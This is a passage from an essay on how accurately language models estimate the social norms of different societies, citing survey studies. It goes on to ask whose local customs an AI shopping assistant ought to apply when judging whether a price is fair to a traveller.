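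The formula also shows why exaggerating the differences between societies would not make the models' estimates more accurate. The error is smallest when *c* equals *r*, so estimates with a correlation of 0.27 should vary only 0.27 times as much as the survey results. GPT-5's estimates already varied more than that. If they had varied as much as the survey results with no improvement in correlation, their relative error would have risen to 1.46.

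The models' estimates were much more accurate for which behaviors people generally accept than for how acceptance differs between societies. Across the scenarios within a society, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the survey. The models correctly rated shouting as less acceptable than talking, but often failed to identify the societies where people mind it most.

The four models' accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models were more accurate for behaviors that respondents objected to mainly as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behavior. If so, models will be least accurate about the customs that people take for granted, which include many entitlements.

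Using the local language helped a little. In tests with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimates varied more. But the extra variation didn't always match the surveyed differences. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, using each society's own language brought only two of the models closer to the surveyed differences. No model's estimates showed the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

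The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, but most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied across scenarios. The smaller errors may therefore not be due to the models having more information about those societies.

The models did no better at recognizing how norms had changed. Someone who predicted that every scenario had become more acceptable over twenty years would have been right 56 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65 percent of the time, and the other three models 46 to 52 percent.

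When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three models gave ratings closest to the ones they had estimated for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, and between 3 and 23 other societies were a better match. A designer who names no society is therefore likely to get the model's estimate of American norms, which may not suit Americans either.

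Newer systems might do better, since these models already have successors and two of the four answered without any reasoning. The study also covers everyday conduct, not property or harm. Bargaining is its only behavior directly related to prices, and GPT-5's correlation for it averaged 0.12. That is a poor score, but judging whether bargaining is appropriate in a restaurant is different from judging whether a customer is owed the usual price.

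The studies of models and entitlements don't fill this gap. The ownership study had human respondents from only one country, and researchers translated the snow shovel question to test whether GPT-4 had memorized it. A better test would use contrasts like those in Gao's survey. A researcher could ask a model what percentage of people in Canada and in China would object to the photocopying employee's wage cut, and what percentage would object to the replacement's lower wage. An accurate model should predict a much larger difference between the two percentages in Canada than in China. The researcher would need new human answers for comparison, since Gao's are public and the Canadian ones are forty years old.

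### Whose baseline should a system use?

A system with complete information about every society's norms would still have to choose between them when the people involved came from different places. Suppose a visitor from Toronto is caught in a rainstorm in Tianjin, where a shop has just raised the price of its umbrellas from ¥15 to ¥20. She has a shopping assistant on her phone that is supposed to warn her about unfair prices. She loses ¥5 if the shop owes her the old price, but otherwise she is paying the normal price for an umbrella in the rain. The assistant has to choose which society's norms to use in deciding what the shop owes her.

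The assistant could follow local custom. Visitors can learn what is customary in Tianjin, but the shopkeeper can't be expected to know what is customary in every visitor's hometown. A common standard also gives the same verdict to two customers who pay the same price. But local custom may be unjust or unclear. In Gao's survey, 47 percent of the Chinese non-students called the umbrella price unfair, so siding with the majority would ignore the view of nearly half the group. If the visitor had ordered the umbrella online from abroad, it would also be unclear which place counted as local.

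Using the visitor's own baseline has some appeal because she is the one who might be harmed, she never agreed to the customs of Tianjin, and it would explain why she feels cheated. As a general rule, though, it would let people increase what others owe them by expecting more, and it would be worst for those who have learned to expect little. If a company made the same pay cut in two countries, the cut would count as harmless to employees used to bad treatment but harmful to their colleagues abroad.

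A more protective rule would use whichever baseline gives the affected person more. This would prevent the company from exploiting low expectations, but it does not account for the other party. The visitor's claim to an umbrella at ¥15 also limits what the shopkeeper may charge. In a dispute over the cottage, the occupant and the original owner could each cite a custom that favored them, and the rule could not protect both. It might also let whoever is most easily offended decide whether a couple may kiss in a park.

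Another possibility is to count something as harm only if both societies would. Nobody would then have to meet a standard that their own society rejects, and the surveys suggest societies agree about a lot. For example, most people in all four of Gao's groups thought the grocer could pass on his costs. But this approach always favors the person accused of harm when the two societies disagree, as they do about the umbrella, and it would let a wrong go unrecognized whenever one of the societies accepted it.

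People can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on terms in advance. If a company and a worker abroad agree on how her pay may change, neither has to guess which country's custom applies. This is the best solution when both sides understand the terms and can realistically refuse them. A visitor caught in a downpour with only one shop in sight is less able to refuse the shopkeeper's terms. An agreement between two people also can't settle what either of them owes to others.

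Where there is no fair agreement, local custom seems the most practical starting point, as long as it doesn't override basic protections such as those against theft and violence. The shopping assistant could also avoid taking sides by telling the visitor that the price was ¥15 before the storm and that people in Tianjin disagree about such increases, then letting her decide. A system that sets the shop's prices can't stay neutral in this way, because it has to choose a price.
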